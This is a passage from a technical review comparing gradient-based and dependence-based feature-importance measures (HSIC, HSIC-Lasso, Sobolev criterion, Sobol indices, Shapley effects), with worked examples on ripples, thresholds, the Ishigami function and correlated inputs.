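Mroueh, Sercu and colleagues (2019), in *Sobolev Independence Criterion*, differentiate a different function. They train a critic h(x, y) to distinguish real pairs of inputs and outcomes from shuffled pairs, in which each input vector X comes with an outcome Ỹ from a randomly chosen row. In the bicycle data, a shuffled pair might combine the weather of a January day with the rentals of a day in July. If X and Y were independent, shuffling would make no difference. The critic maximises

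E[h(X, Y)] − E[h(X, Ỹ)] − (λ/2)·(Σ_j β_j)² − (ρ/2)·E[h(X, Ỹ)²]

where β_j = √E[(∂h(X, Ỹ)/∂X_j)²]

The first two terms reward high values on real pairs and low values on shuffled ones. The last term keeps the critic from growing without limit. The term with λ penalises slopes and works like the Lasso penalty, pushing the critic to ignore inputs that do little to separate the two kinds of pair. The importance score of input j is its share of the total slope:

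η_j = β_j / Σ_k β_k

Horel and colleagues used nearly the same formula, but applied it to a predictor. Without the slope penalty, the best possible critic is

h(x, y) = (r(x, y) − 1)/ρ

where r(x, y) is how many times more often x and y occur together in the data than after shuffling. If the weather of a warm, dry Saturday occurs with 6,000 rentals three times as often as chance would produce, r is 3 and h is 2/ρ.

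This ratio equals the probability density of y given all the inputs divided by the overall density of y. If X_j adds no information about y once the other inputs are known, the ratio does not change with X_j, so its slope with respect to X_j is zero. The Sobolev criterion therefore concerns conditional dependence, while HSIC-Lasso can select only inputs that are marginally dependent on y. In practice, the slope penalty and the limits of training make the link between the Sobolev criterion and conditional dependence approximate.

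The critic can be a weighted sum of fixed functions, which makes the optimisation convex, or a neural network, which makes it non-convex. Training alternates between improving the critic and updating the scores η_j. In the convex version, the criterion's value at the optimum is (λ/2)(Σ_j β_j)² plus two terms that depend on the critic as a whole and belong to no single feature, so it is not exactly the sum of feature scores that Mroueh and colleagues describe.

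One test of the scores used data from 479 cancer cell lines with 7,251 genetic features to predict response to the drug PLX4720. A random forest trained on the ten highest-scoring features had a mean squared error of 0.817, compared with 0.830 for ten features selected by the elastic net, a close relative of the Lasso. With a neural network, the elastic net's features had the lower error, 0.663 compared with 0.706. All four figures varied by more than 0.15 between random splits, so neither set of features was clearly better in this experiment.

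The top feature was the BRAF V600E mutation, which the drug is designed to target. It scored 0.0118 and the tenth feature scored 0.0094, both far above the average of 0.00014. The method therefore clearly separated a group of promising features, but the scores within the group are so close that their order means little.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for HIV mutations that cause resistance to 15 drugs, selecting those whose scores exceeded their knockoffs' scores by a wide enough margin. Across all drugs, the critic's scores produced 182 true and 63 false discoveries, while the same procedure with a linear model produced 196 true and 83 false. For two drugs, the linear model produced no discoveries, while the critic's scores produced seven for one and eight for the other, all true. For one class of three drugs, about half of the discoveries were false with either method.

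### Sensitivity maps: differentiating HSIC itself

Slopes and dependence can also meet in a single formula. The estimate of HSIC depends on every number in the dataset, so one can ask how it would change if a single number changed slightly. Pérez-Suay and Camps-Valls (2016), in *Sensitivity Maps of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, compute this derivative for every example i and feature j. With one Gaussian kernel of width σ over all the features, it is

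S_ij = −(2/(σ²n²)) · Σ_k L̄_ik · K_ik · (X_ij − X_kj)

where K is the Gram matrix of the inputs and L̄ is the centred Gram matrix of the outputs. (The paper prints a trace over the whole matrix, which would always be zero. The derivative is the sum for row i.) Squaring these values and averaging them over the examples gives a score for each feature:

s_j = (1/n) Σ_i S_ij²

Averaging over the features instead gives a score for each example, which can help identify unusual data points.

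In the three-point example with Y = X², the derivative of HSIC with respect to X is −0.018 at X = −1, zero at X = 0 and 0.018 at X = 1. Moving the outer points further from the centre would therefore increase HSIC, because they would be easier to tell apart from the middle point. The formula resembles the mean squared derivative, but it differentiates HSIC, a measure of dependence, so S_ij does not measure how much Y changes when X_j changes.

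As a result, a strongly informative feature can have almost no sensitivity. For example, a feature might have two equally common values that perfectly determine a binary output. If the values are four kernel widths apart, its HSIC is about 2.5 times as high as if they were one width apart, but the derivatives are about 450 times smaller. At four widths, the kernel similarity between the two values is already almost zero, so moving them further apart barely increases HSIC. Input gradients have the same weakness when a network's output has levelled off near certainty.

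Even so, the scores worked well in one practical test. Pérez-Suay and Camps-Valls used 135 field measurements of chlorophyll in Spanish crops and satellite readings in 62 spectral bands. They selected 10, 15 or 20 bands with each method and trained a Gaussian process to predict chlorophyll. Methods based on HSIC beat correlation and mutual information, and the sensitivity scores raised the correlation between predicted and measured values by about 7%. Most methods selected bands linked to leaf pigments, while HSIC and its sensitivity scores also selected bands linked to cell structure. A band can be useful without being among those most strongly dependent on chlorophyll, but a single dataset of 135 measurements is weak evidence that sensitivity scores select useful bands reliably.

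### Slopes and networks are separate choices

The four methods show that a score can use slopes without explaining a predictor, and can explain a predictor without using slopes.

| Method | Uses slopes? | Output it concerns | Where the inputs come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC attribution | No | Network output f(X) | Independent random masks |
| GraphLIME | No | Network output f(X) | Real neighbouring items |
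| Sobolev independence criterion | Yes, of a critic | Target Y | The data, with outcomes shuffled for comparison |
| HSIC sensitivity maps | Yes, of HSIC | Target Y | The data |

Several of these methods can move to the other column of the two-by-two table if the labels are swapped for the network's predictions, with no change to their formulas. GraphLIME is HSIC-Lasso with this swap, and the same swap turns a sensitivity map of the data into one of the network's predictions. To find out why a gradient ranking and an HSIC-Lasso ranking disagree, one can therefore first run HSIC-Lasso with f(X) in place of the labels. Any remaining disagreement cannot come from errors in the network's predictions or noise in the labels.

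HSIC attribution is not as easy to apply to the target Y. A network returns a score for any input, including a photograph with half its patches painted black, but a dataset contains outcomes only for the combinations of inputs that occurred. Measuring the effect of independent changes on Y therefore requires either a new experiment or a model of how Y responds.

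## Steep inputs and influential inputs: disagreement when inputs are independent

A gradient ranking and a dependence ranking can disagree even when the inputs are independent and the network has learned the target function exactly. The disagreement then can't come from redundancy, since no input carries information about another, or from prediction errors, since f(X) is the same variable as Y. In the three main examples below (a ripple, a threshold and a standard test function), all the inputs also share one distribution and one kernel width, so HSIC-Lasso ranks the inputs it selects by their individual HSIC with the output. The total Sobol index is a reference for how much each input changes the output over that input's whole range.

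Small networks can come close to this ideal. In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) trained a network with two hidden layers on 48,000 examples of the Ishigami function, a standard three-input test function described below. The sum of the total Sobol indices, which rises above 1 when inputs interact, averaged 1.241 for the network and is 1.24 for the function. As with the Lorenz-63 network, this agreement doesn't prove that the slopes also matched.

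### A small, fast ripple

Let X_1 and X_2 be uniform between 0 and 1, and let f = X_1 + 0.1·sin(50·X_2). As X_1 goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. X_2 adds a ripple that shifts the output by at most 0.1 in either direction but completes almost eight cycles over the same range.

| | X_1 | X_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared derivative, ν_j | 1 | 12.4 |
| Variance contributed | 0.083 | 0.005 |
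| Total Sobol index | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Poincaré bound on that index | 1.15 | 14.3 |
| HSIC with linear kernels (squared correlation) | 0.94 | 0.0005 |

The derivative with respect to X_2 is 5·cos(50·X_2), and its square averages about 25/2. The gradient ranking therefore places X_2 above X_1 by a factor of 12, although X_1 accounts for 94% of the variance. The Poincaré bound, which uses ν_j to bound the total Sobol index from above, is uninformative here because it exceeds 1 for both inputs.

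The gradient ranking and the Sobol ranking disagree when the ripple's amplitude is between about 0.03 and 0.41. In that range, X_2 has the larger ν_j but contributes less variance than X_1. Both rankings put X_1 first below this range and X_2 first above it.

If the ripple's amplitude is 1, X_2 contributes 86% of the variance. The gradient ranking is now right, but the dependence ranking is wrong because the squared correlation with the output is 0.14 for X_1 and only 0.008 for X_2. A Gaussian kernel as wide as the input's standard deviation (0.29) has the same weakness. Two values of X_2 half a cycle apart can produce opposite extremes of the ripple, yet their kernel similarity is 0.98. A much narrower kernel would detect the ripple, but someone would have to suspect the ripple was there before choosing that kernel.

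### Why slopes favour fast effects

For an input that is uniform between 0 and 1, the part of f that varies with X_j is a sum of cosine waves, cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on. The variance X_j contributes is the sum of the waves' variances. ν_j is the same sum, but with the variance of the m-th wave multiplied by π²m². The slowest wave has the smallest factor, π², which gives the constant 1/π² in the Poincaré bound.

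The total Sobol index weights waves of all frequencies equally. Gradient-based measures give more weight to higher-frequency waves, while dependence-based measures with a Gaussian kernel give them less.

The ratio of ν_j to the variance contributed depends only on the shape of an effect, since doubling its height multiplies both by four:

| Shape of the effect on [0, 1] | ν_j divided by variance |
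|---|---|
| Half a wave, cos(πx) | 9.9 |
| Straight line | 12 |
| V shape | 48 |
| Smooth threshold (k = 100, defined below) | 69 |
| Ripple, sin(50x) | 2,475 |

The ripple can therefore rank above a straight-line effect that contributes up to 206 times as much variance.

An experiment in *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) fits this account of kernels. It compared HSIC and distance correlation with Sobol indices on additive functions, using 1,000 simulated points and 100 repetitions. Each input's share of the total score differed from its Sobol share by up to 20%, and the dependence measures gave extra weight to linear effects. A kernel that favours slow waves should favour linear effects, because slow waves make up nearly all of a straight line.

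### A threshold that sharpens

Many quantities change abruptly at a threshold, such as a tax bill at an income limit. A sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − ½))), is a smooth version of such a step, and k sets its steepness. Its slope is k·s·(1 − s), so

ν = ∫ k²s²(1 − s)² dx = k ∫ s(1 − s) ds ≈ k/6

The second equality uses ds = k·s·(1 − s)·dx. The result is approximate because s does not quite reach 0 or 1 at the ends of the range.

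Adding a second input gives something to rank the threshold against. For f = s(X_1) + 2·X_2, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1:

| Steepness k | ν_1 | ν_2 | Squared correlation, X_1 | Squared correlation, X_2 | Total Sobol index, X_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Exact step | 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

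The gradient ranking puts X_2 first until k reaches 24, then X_1 by a growing margin. It changes again at an exact step, where ν_1 is zero, as for any step function. Yet the functions in the last two rows are almost the same, with outputs that differ by more than 0.01 only when X_1 is within 0.005 of the threshold. HSIC barely changes between these rows, and with Gaussian kernels it approaches its value for the step as k grows.

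A steep threshold also makes ν_1 hard to estimate. At k = 10,000, its true value is about 1,667, but 92% of that comes from a band 0.0004 wide. A random sample of 1,000 points has no points in that band about two times in three.

### The Ishigami function

Ripples and thresholds are extreme shapes, but the rankings can also reverse on a smooth function with no rapid oscillation. Da Veiga used this version of the Ishigami function, with three independent inputs uniform between −π and π:

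f = sin X_1 + 5·sin² X_2 + 0.1·X_3⁴·sin X_1

Its mean squared derivatives follow from the averages of X_3⁴, X_3⁶ and X_3⁸, which are π⁴/5, π⁶/7 and π⁸/9:

- **X_1:** The derivative is cos X_1·(1 + 0.1·X_3⁴). The square of the cosine averages ½ and the square of the bracket averages 15.44, so ν_1 = 7.7.
- **X_2:** The derivative is 5·sin(2·X_2), so ν_2 = 25/2 = 12.5.
- **X_3:** The derivative is 0.4·X_3³·sin X_1, so ν_3 = 0.16 × π⁶/7 × ½ = 11.0.

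For the total Sobol indices, the two terms containing X_1 combine into sin X_1·(1 + 0.1·X_3⁴), which has mean zero and variance ½ × 15.44 = 7.72. The X_2 term has variance 25/8 = 3.13, so the output's variance is 10.84. Only part of the combined term varies with X_3, and that part has variance ½ × 0.01 × Var(X_3⁴) = 3.37.

| | X_1 | X_2 | X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance involving the input | 7.72 | 3.13 | 3.37 |
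| Total Sobol index | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ν_j divided by variance | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Mean squared derivative, ν_j | 7.7 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

One order is the exact reverse of the other. The effect of X_1 completes one cycle over the range and the effect of X_2 completes two, while X_3⁴ is almost flat in the middle and steep at both ends. The Poincaré constant for this range is 4, which gives bounds of 2.8, 4.6 and 4.1, all of them uninformative.

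The rankings by variance and by slope are exact reversals of each other only when the coefficient of sin² X_2 is between about 4.7 and 5.2. Hahn and colleagues used 7, which raises the total index of X_2 to 0.44 and lowers the total index of X_3 to 0.24. X_1 still ranks first by variance and last by slope, so that part of the disagreement does not depend on a finely chosen coefficient.

### How HSIC detects X_3

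The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of the output's variance explained by how the average output changes with that input. It is zero for X_3 because sin X_1 averages zero, so the average output is 2.5 at every value of X_3. But X_3 changes the output's standard deviation, which is 1.9 when X_3 = 0 and 7.8 when X_3 is at either end of its range. HSIC with Gaussian kernels responds to such changes, while HSIC with linear kernels is zero for both X_2 and X_3.

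Da Veiga estimated the scores from 200 points and repeated the calculation 100 times. The first-order index of X_3 was negligible, but HSIC, distance correlation and the other dependence measures all detected X_3. Distance correlation closely followed the total Sobol indices and needed only 200 evaluations of the function. The total indices needed 600, a number that grows with the number of inputs.

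Da Veiga takes the result as a sign that distance correlation could detect any interaction. One function cannot establish that, and the light switches on the staircase are a counterexample. The total indices of X_2 and X_3 also differ by only 0.02, so the close match is weak evidence that distance correlation can rank those two correctly.

A second test replaced the output with 1 if f exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, call this target sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that influence whether the output enters a critical range, such as the range in which a structure fails. Da Veiga's HSIC scores put X_3 first. X_3 matters so much here because f can exceed 10 only if X_3 is more than 2.5 away from zero. Gradients cannot rank the inputs, since a 0-or-1 output has zero slope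 almost everywhere.

Adding an input to a group can lower the group's HSIC, though it never lowers the share of variance that the group explains. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, modify the kernels to prevent this drop in HSIC. They then define first-order and total HSIC indices that lie between 0 and 1, as Sobol indices do.

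### Small errors and large changes

Steepness is the right quantity for judging the effect of small changes. Suppose the two inputs of the original ripple function come from sensors with normally distributed errors. The table gives the typical (root mean square) change in the output when only one sensor is in error.

| Standard deviation of the error | Change caused by X_1 | Change caused by X_2 |
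|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0035 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For errors well below 0.1, an engineer with money for one better sensor should spend it on X_2, which ranks higher by gradient. Someone defending a model against an attacker who can alter each input only slightly should also focus on X_2. For errors of 0.3, about as large as the input's standard deviation, X_1 matters three times as much as X_2. Yasin and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from importance, and in this example the difference is the size of the input change.

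Measuring slopes over larger steps, as the Morris method does, is a compromise. Kucherenko and Iooss criticize the method because it cannot properly measure effects much finer than its step. For example, a step of 0.126 in X_2 covers one full ripple, so it would show no effect.

*Global Activity Scores* argues for larger steps using a function of ten inputs with added random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, less than 2% of the output's, ν_j no longer identified the important inputs. A score based on larger steps ranked all but two of the inputs in the same order as the total Sobol indices. ν_j failed because its slopes were estimated with steps of 0.001. At that step size, the noise adds 2 × 0.1²/0.001² = 20,000 to every ν_j, while the true values are between 9 and 108. This problem matters for noisy simulators, but backpropagation avoids it by computing a network's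 derivatives exactly.

### When the rankings agree

For a linear function of standardised inputs, ν_j is the squared coefficient of input j, which is also the variance that input contributes. Da Veiga tested a linear function of eight uniform inputs, each with half the coefficient of the one before, along with two inputs that had no effect. With 500 points, the dependence measures gave the same information as the Sobol indices. The first input accounts for 75% of both the variance and the summed ν_j, and the second for 19% of both.

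ν_j and the total Sobol index can agree even when the whole function is not linear. If f is a straight line in each input when the others are fixed, the variance involving X_j equals ν_j times the variance of X_j, even if f contains products of inputs. Da Veiga's second test function was of this kind. It had three main inputs, and its interactions were so weak that the total indices almost equalled the first-order ones. The dependence measures also agreed with the Sobol indices for this function.

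Standardising matters in these cases because ν_j alone does not account for how much an input varies. *Global Activity Scores* also tests a 14-input model of a power grid. One input had the second-largest total Sobol index, at 0.22, but contributed at most 0.003% of the summed ν_j. The inputs' standard deviations ranged from 0 to 47 and the scores were not adjusted for this, so differences in scale may explain part of the gap.

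Ranking inputs by steepness and by influence can give the same order even for a strongly nonlinear function, if every input has the same kind of effect. Kucherenko and Song give the example of a product of V-shaped functions, one per input. The Poincaré bound is 4.9 times the true index for every input, so it still ranks them correctly.

Smoothness alone is not enough. *Global Activity Scores* includes a counterexample by Sobol' and Kucherenko, with four inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1:

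f = (X_1 − ½) + (X_2 − ½) + (X_3 − ½) + (X_4 − ½) + 50·(X_1 − ½)·(X_2 − ½)⁵

X_1 and X_2 both have a total index of 0.289, but ν_1 is 1.2 and ν_2 is 3.3. The function is linear in X_1, but the fifth power makes it steep in X_2 near the ends of X_2's range.

The two families also agree about inputs that have no effect, since both the slope and the true HSIC are then zero. HSIC has to be estimated from a sample, but a small one can be enough. Da Veiga used 50 points to test a function in which only five of 30 inputs mattered. HSIC separated the five from the rest, and HSIC-Lasso selected them almost every time.

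## Redundant inputs: how each score divides credit among correlated features

The inputs to a real network are usually correlated. For example, larger houses tend to have more rooms, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have nearly the same brightness. If two inputs carry the same information about the output, a score can give full credit to both, divide the credit between them, or give it all to one. Gradients, HSIC and HSIC-Lasso assign this credit differently, even when the network predicts perfectly.

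Three small examples show how the scores differ. They use standardised variables and linear kernels, so the HSIC between two variables is their squared correlation, which is 1 for a variable with itself. HSIC-Lasso rewards dependence on the output and penalises overlap between the selected features, and with these simplifications it can be solved by hand.

### Exact duplicates

Suppose two sensors record the same temperature, so that X_1 = X_2, and the target Y is that temperature. Any network of the form

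f(X) = a·X_1 + (1 − a)·X_2

predicts Y perfectly, whatever the value of a. Its slopes are a and 1 − a, which could be 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or even 5 and −4. No test on data from these two sensors can tell such networks apart, yet the mean squared derivatives are 25 and 16 in the last case and 0.25 each in the case before it.

The value of a depends on how the network is trained. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this linear model, both weights receive the same adjustment because the two inputs always have the same value, so the difference between the weights never changes. For example, starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3. If the starting weights are random, either sensor is equally likely to rank first. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, makes the two weights equal. A Lasso penalty does not, because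 the penalty is the same for every a between 0 and 1.

Marginal HSIC gives both sensors a score of 1, so they tie. In HSIC-Lasso, the objective depends on the two coefficients only through their sum s = α_1 + α_2:

½ − s + ½s² + λs

The minimum is at s = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, the two coefficients must add up to 0.8, but the pairs (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8) are equally good. Which one is returned depends on the software. An algorithm that starts from zero and updates one coefficient at a time gives the whole 0.8 to whichever sensor it reaches first, so swapping the two sensors' columns in the data file reverses their ranking.

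Yamada and colleagues write that when two features depend strongly on each other, one of their coefficients tends towards zero. The objective doesn't require this when the features are exact copies. They also note that the method works with other penalties, including the elastic net, which adds the squared coefficients to the Lasso penalty. For exact copies, the elastic net would make splitting the weight evenly between them the only solution.

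Duplicates can also change how the other inputs rank. Suppose Y = X + 0.2·Z, where X and Z are independent, and the data contain ten copies of X. A network that spreads its weight evenly across the copies has a slope of 0.1 in each copy and 0.2 in Z. The gradient ranking therefore puts Z above every copy (ν_j is 0.04 for Z and 0.01 for each copy), although X contributes 25 times as much variance. Marginal HSIC gives each copy 0.96 and Z only 0.04, so someone who selects the top ten features gets ten copies of X and misses Z. HSIC-Lasso does better than either, because it selects Z once λ is below about 0.038, regardless of the number of copies of X.

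### A proxy for the real input

Now let Y = X_1, and let X_2 be a proxy correlated at 0.9 with X_1 that adds no information about Y once X_1 is known. For example, a property tax might depend only on floor area, while the dataset also includes the number of rooms. A network that has learned the rule exactly has a slope of 1 for X_1 and 0 for X_2, but marginal HSIC gives X_2 a score of 0.81.

HSIC-Lasso agrees with the gradient in this case. If it selects only X_1, the coefficient is α_1 = 1 − λ. The proxy stays out as long as its relevance minus its redundancy is no more than λ:

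HSIC(X_2, Y) − α_1·HSIC(X_2, X_1) = 0.81 − 0.81·(1 − λ) = 0.81·λ

This is below λ for every positive penalty, so α_2 = 0. The same argument works for any proxy that is not an exact copy, even with noise added to Y. It also works with Gaussian kernels if all the variables use the same width and X_1 and X_2 have the same distribution.

The agreement depends on the network having learned a slope near zero for X_2, which the data only weakly favor. A network with a slope of 0.5 on each input still explains 95% of the variance of Y, and would explain 99.5% if the correlation were 0.99. The variance of X_1 + X_2 is 3.8 and the variance of X_1 − X_2 is only 0.2, so the data constrain the sum of the slopes far more tightly than their difference.

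Other parts of the training procedure can then determine the difference between the slopes. For example, adding a weight-decay penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to a linear model's mean squared error gives slopes of about 0.73 and 0.23, and the model still explains 98.5% of the variance. The penalty sensibly evened out the credit between duplicates, but here it gives a slope of about 0.23 to an input that has no effect of its own.

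In an experiment in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* (Fluri, 2024), several attribution methods identified a neural network's important inputs well when the inputs were barely correlated, but considerably less well as the correlation rose. Adding irrelevant inputs made little difference.

### A summary of two causes

HSIC-Lasso and the gradient can also select completely different inputs. Let X_1 and X_2 be independent, and let

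Y = (X_1 + X_2)/√2

so that Y also has variance 1. A third input, X_3, has a correlation of 0.95 with Y and is otherwise noise. Y might be a household's energy use, X_1 its use of gas, X_2 its use of electricity, and X_3 a rough estimate of the total.

X_1 and X_2 together determine Y exactly, so the best network computes their sum and ignores X_3. Its mean squared derivatives are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Marginal HSIC puts the inputs in the opposite order, with 0.5 for each cause and 0.90 for the summary. The HSIC-Lasso coefficients depend on the penalty:

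| λ | α_1 | α_2 | α_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

At λ = 0.2, HSIC-Lasso selects only X_3, the input that the network ignores. With α_3 = 0.9025 − 0.2 = 0.7025, the remaining score of X_1 is 0.5 − 0.7025 × 0.451 = 0.183. This is below λ, so X_1 gets zero weight under the optimality condition. HSIC-Lasso selects the two causes only when λ falls below about 0.169.

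The summary stays in the lead even without a penalty, which may seem odd when X_1 and X_2 predict Y perfectly. HSIC-Lasso, however, can reproduce the similarities in Y only with a weighted sum of each feature's own similarities. For two examples with values (x_1, x_2) and (x_1′, x_2′), the similarity in Y is

½·(x_1x_1′ + x_2x_2′ + x_1x_2′ + x_2x_1′)

The kernels of X_1 and X_2 supply the first two products but not the last two, which mix the features. Together, these two kernels can reproduce half of the squared similarities in Y, while the kernel of X_3 alone reproduces 81%.

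When the cause of Y is split among more inputs, a summary of them can more easily outrank each one by HSIC. If Y is the sum of 20 independent inputs with equal weights, each has an HSIC of 0.05 with Y. A summary then needs a correlation of only about 0.23 with Y to outrank them all. Many real datasets include summaries, such as totals, averages and expert ratings, alongside the measurements behind them.

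Selecting X_3, as HSIC-Lasso does, is right for someone who can record only one input, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the network computes.

### Slopes where there are no data

Duplicates are an extreme case of a general problem with gradients. Training compares f with the target only at points that occur in the data. If the data lie on a line or a curved surface in input space, they determine how f changes along that surface, but its slopes in directions that leave the surface depend instead on the starting weights, the penalties and the network's architecture. A partial derivative usually mixes the two kinds of slope, since changing one input alone takes a point off the surface.

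In the duplicate example, the surface is the line X_1 = X_2. If both sensors rise by one degree, the output rises by a + (1 − a) = 1 for every network in the family, including the one with slopes of 5 and −4. Only the split between the sensors is arbitrary. The two slopes form the gradient vector, which has one component along the line and another at right angles to it. The component along the line always has length 0.71, which is the full length of the gradient for slopes of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 11% of it for slopes of 5 and −4.

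Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured this fraction in image classifiers. To know the surface exactly, they trained a generator that turns ten numbers into a picture of a handwritten digit with 1,024 pixels. The realistic pictures therefore form a ten-dimensional surface (the data manifold), and differentiating the generator gives the directions along it at any picture. They then trained a classifier on the generated pictures and compared its gradients with those directions:

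| Direction | Average fraction of its length along the data surface |
|---|---|
| Random direction | about 0.10 |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 |
| Input-times-gradient, standard training | 0.40 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 |

Adversarial training means training on inputs altered slightly to fool the network. The classifier with standard training was more than 99% accurate, yet the part of its gradient along directions in which realistic digits vary had only 0.31 of the gradient's full length, or about a tenth of its squared length. Since ν_j averages squared slopes, roughly 90% of its total over all pixels would come from directions in which no realistic digit varies.

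During training, the fraction began at the random level, rose quickly in the early steps, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also enlarged the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, which creates 64 times as many pixels without adding information. The fraction fell for every gradient-based method they tried.

Better accuracy does not solve the problem. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can have zero test error while almost half of its gradients lie along the surface and almost half at right angles to it. The proof uses a constructed task and an idealised, infinitely wide network, but a simulation with an ordinary two-layer network gave a similar result.

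Classifiers have another source of arbitrary slopes, even when the inputs are independent. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For instance, adding 10·X_1 to each logit raises every logit's slope in X_1 by 10, even if X_1 has no effect on any prediction. Differentiating a probability or the difference between two logits avoids this problem.

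Logit gradients nevertheless often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit can also act as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient would then reflect what images of that class look like in the data, which may not be what separates the class from others.

The researchers trained four versions of the same network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, varying the penalty used in training. Penalising the size of the gradients lowered one version's accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%. The researchers then replaced the pixels that each version's gradients ranked as least important and measured the unpenalised network's accuracy on the altered images. The unpenalised network remained more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the gradient-penalised network's gradients than when they were chosen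 using its own. The penalty had made the gradients more informative, so a gradient ranking partly reflects the choice of penalty.

### Derivatives and variance shares for dependent inputs

One way to deal with correlated inputs is to let the derivative follow the data. The ordinary partial derivative with respect to X_2 holds X_1 fixed, though in the data the two usually change together. Lamboni and Kucherenko (2026), in *Active subspace methods and derivative-based Shapley effects for functions with non-independent variables*, work through the proxy example for normal inputs with any correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, they write X_1 as the part that X_2 predicts plus an independent remainder Z:

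X_1 = 0.9·X_2 + 0.44·Z

Substituting this into f = X_1 gives a function of X_2 and Z whose slope in X_2 is 0.9. A house with one standard deviation more rooms than another tends to have a floor area 0.9 standard deviations larger, and its predicted tax rises accordingly. The squared slope is 0.81, the same as the proxy's HSIC with linear kernels. So in this example, the disagreement between slope and dependence disappears once the derivative accounts for the correlation between the features.

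For most of their analysis, Lamboni and Kucherenko prefer a different correction, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by a matrix describing how the inputs vary together. It is meant to find the directions in which a function varies most. In the proxy example it gives 50.1 for X_1 and −49.9 for X_2, and both values grow in magnitude without limit as the correlation approaches 1. These values are hard to interpret as importance, since the output varies by only one standard deviation and tends to rise with X_2.

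Correlated inputs also cause problems for variance shares. In the proxy example, X_2 alone explains 81% of the output's variance, but its total Sobol index, calculated with the usual formula, is zero because X_2 adds nothing once X_1 is known. With independent inputs, the share an input explains alone can never exceed its total index. When inputs are correlated, an input can also explain variance even if its mean squared derivative is zero.

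*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) still splits the output into a part for each input and each interaction, but counts the covariances between these parts as well as their variances, so the shares add up to 1. For f = X_1, the only part is X_1 itself, so the proxy gets a share of zero. The proof requires the joint density of the inputs to be at least some fixed positive fraction of what it would be if they were independent. This rules out exact duplicates and, strictly, correlated normal inputs, although the split is still unique in the proxy example.

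Shapley effects apply Shapley values to the output's variance. For f = X_1 with a correlation of 0.9 between X_1 and X_2, X_2 explains 0.81 of the variance if an observer learns it first and nothing more if the observer already knows X_1. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 0.405. The table lists the results for this example.

| Measure | X_1 | X_2 (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slope | 1 | 0 |
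| Slope that follows the data | 1 | 0.9 |
| Variance explained by the input alone | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total Sobol index, usual formula | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Variance share with covariances | 1 | 0 |

Each of these is a reasonable extension of a score that works for independent inputs, for which the variance measures in the table would all be 1 and 0. They differ because each uses a different rule to assign credit for information the inputs share.

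For independent inputs, the Shapley effect lies between the share of variance an input explains alone and its total index, and derivatives give an upper bound on all three. These inequalities can fail when inputs are correlated. In *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, Lamboni (2026) defines new main and total indices for dependent inputs and proves that the Shapley effect again lies between them. The paper also gives upper bounds, some of which use ordinary gradients, so a small bound can again identify an unimportant input.

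The computation needed for these indices rises steeply with the number of inputs that depend on one another. With ten such inputs and a sample size of 1,000, Lamboni's formula can require up to about five million evaluations of the function. For networks with hundreds of correlated inputs, only the bounds, which take less computation, are practical.

Scoring a whole group of duplicate or near-duplicate features at once is often more useful than scoring each one, because the data determine the effect of the group but not of its members. Not every method can score groups. *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices* (2021) notes that earlier derivative-based measures for dependent inputs could score one input at a time, but not a pair from the same dependent group.

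### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain single predictions have argued about the same problem since around 2019. To work out what a feature contributes, they need the model's average output when only some features are known. Some fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones, while others use values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. Chen and colleagues call the first approach true to the model and the second true to the data.

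Their example is the linear model f = X_1 + 2·X_2 + 3·X_3, at a point where every input equals 1 and every mean is 0. The version true to the model gives credits of 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If X_2 and X_3 have a correlation of 0.9, the version true to the data gives 1, 2.45 and 2.55. As that correlation approaches 1, the credits for X_2 and X_3 converge to the same value.

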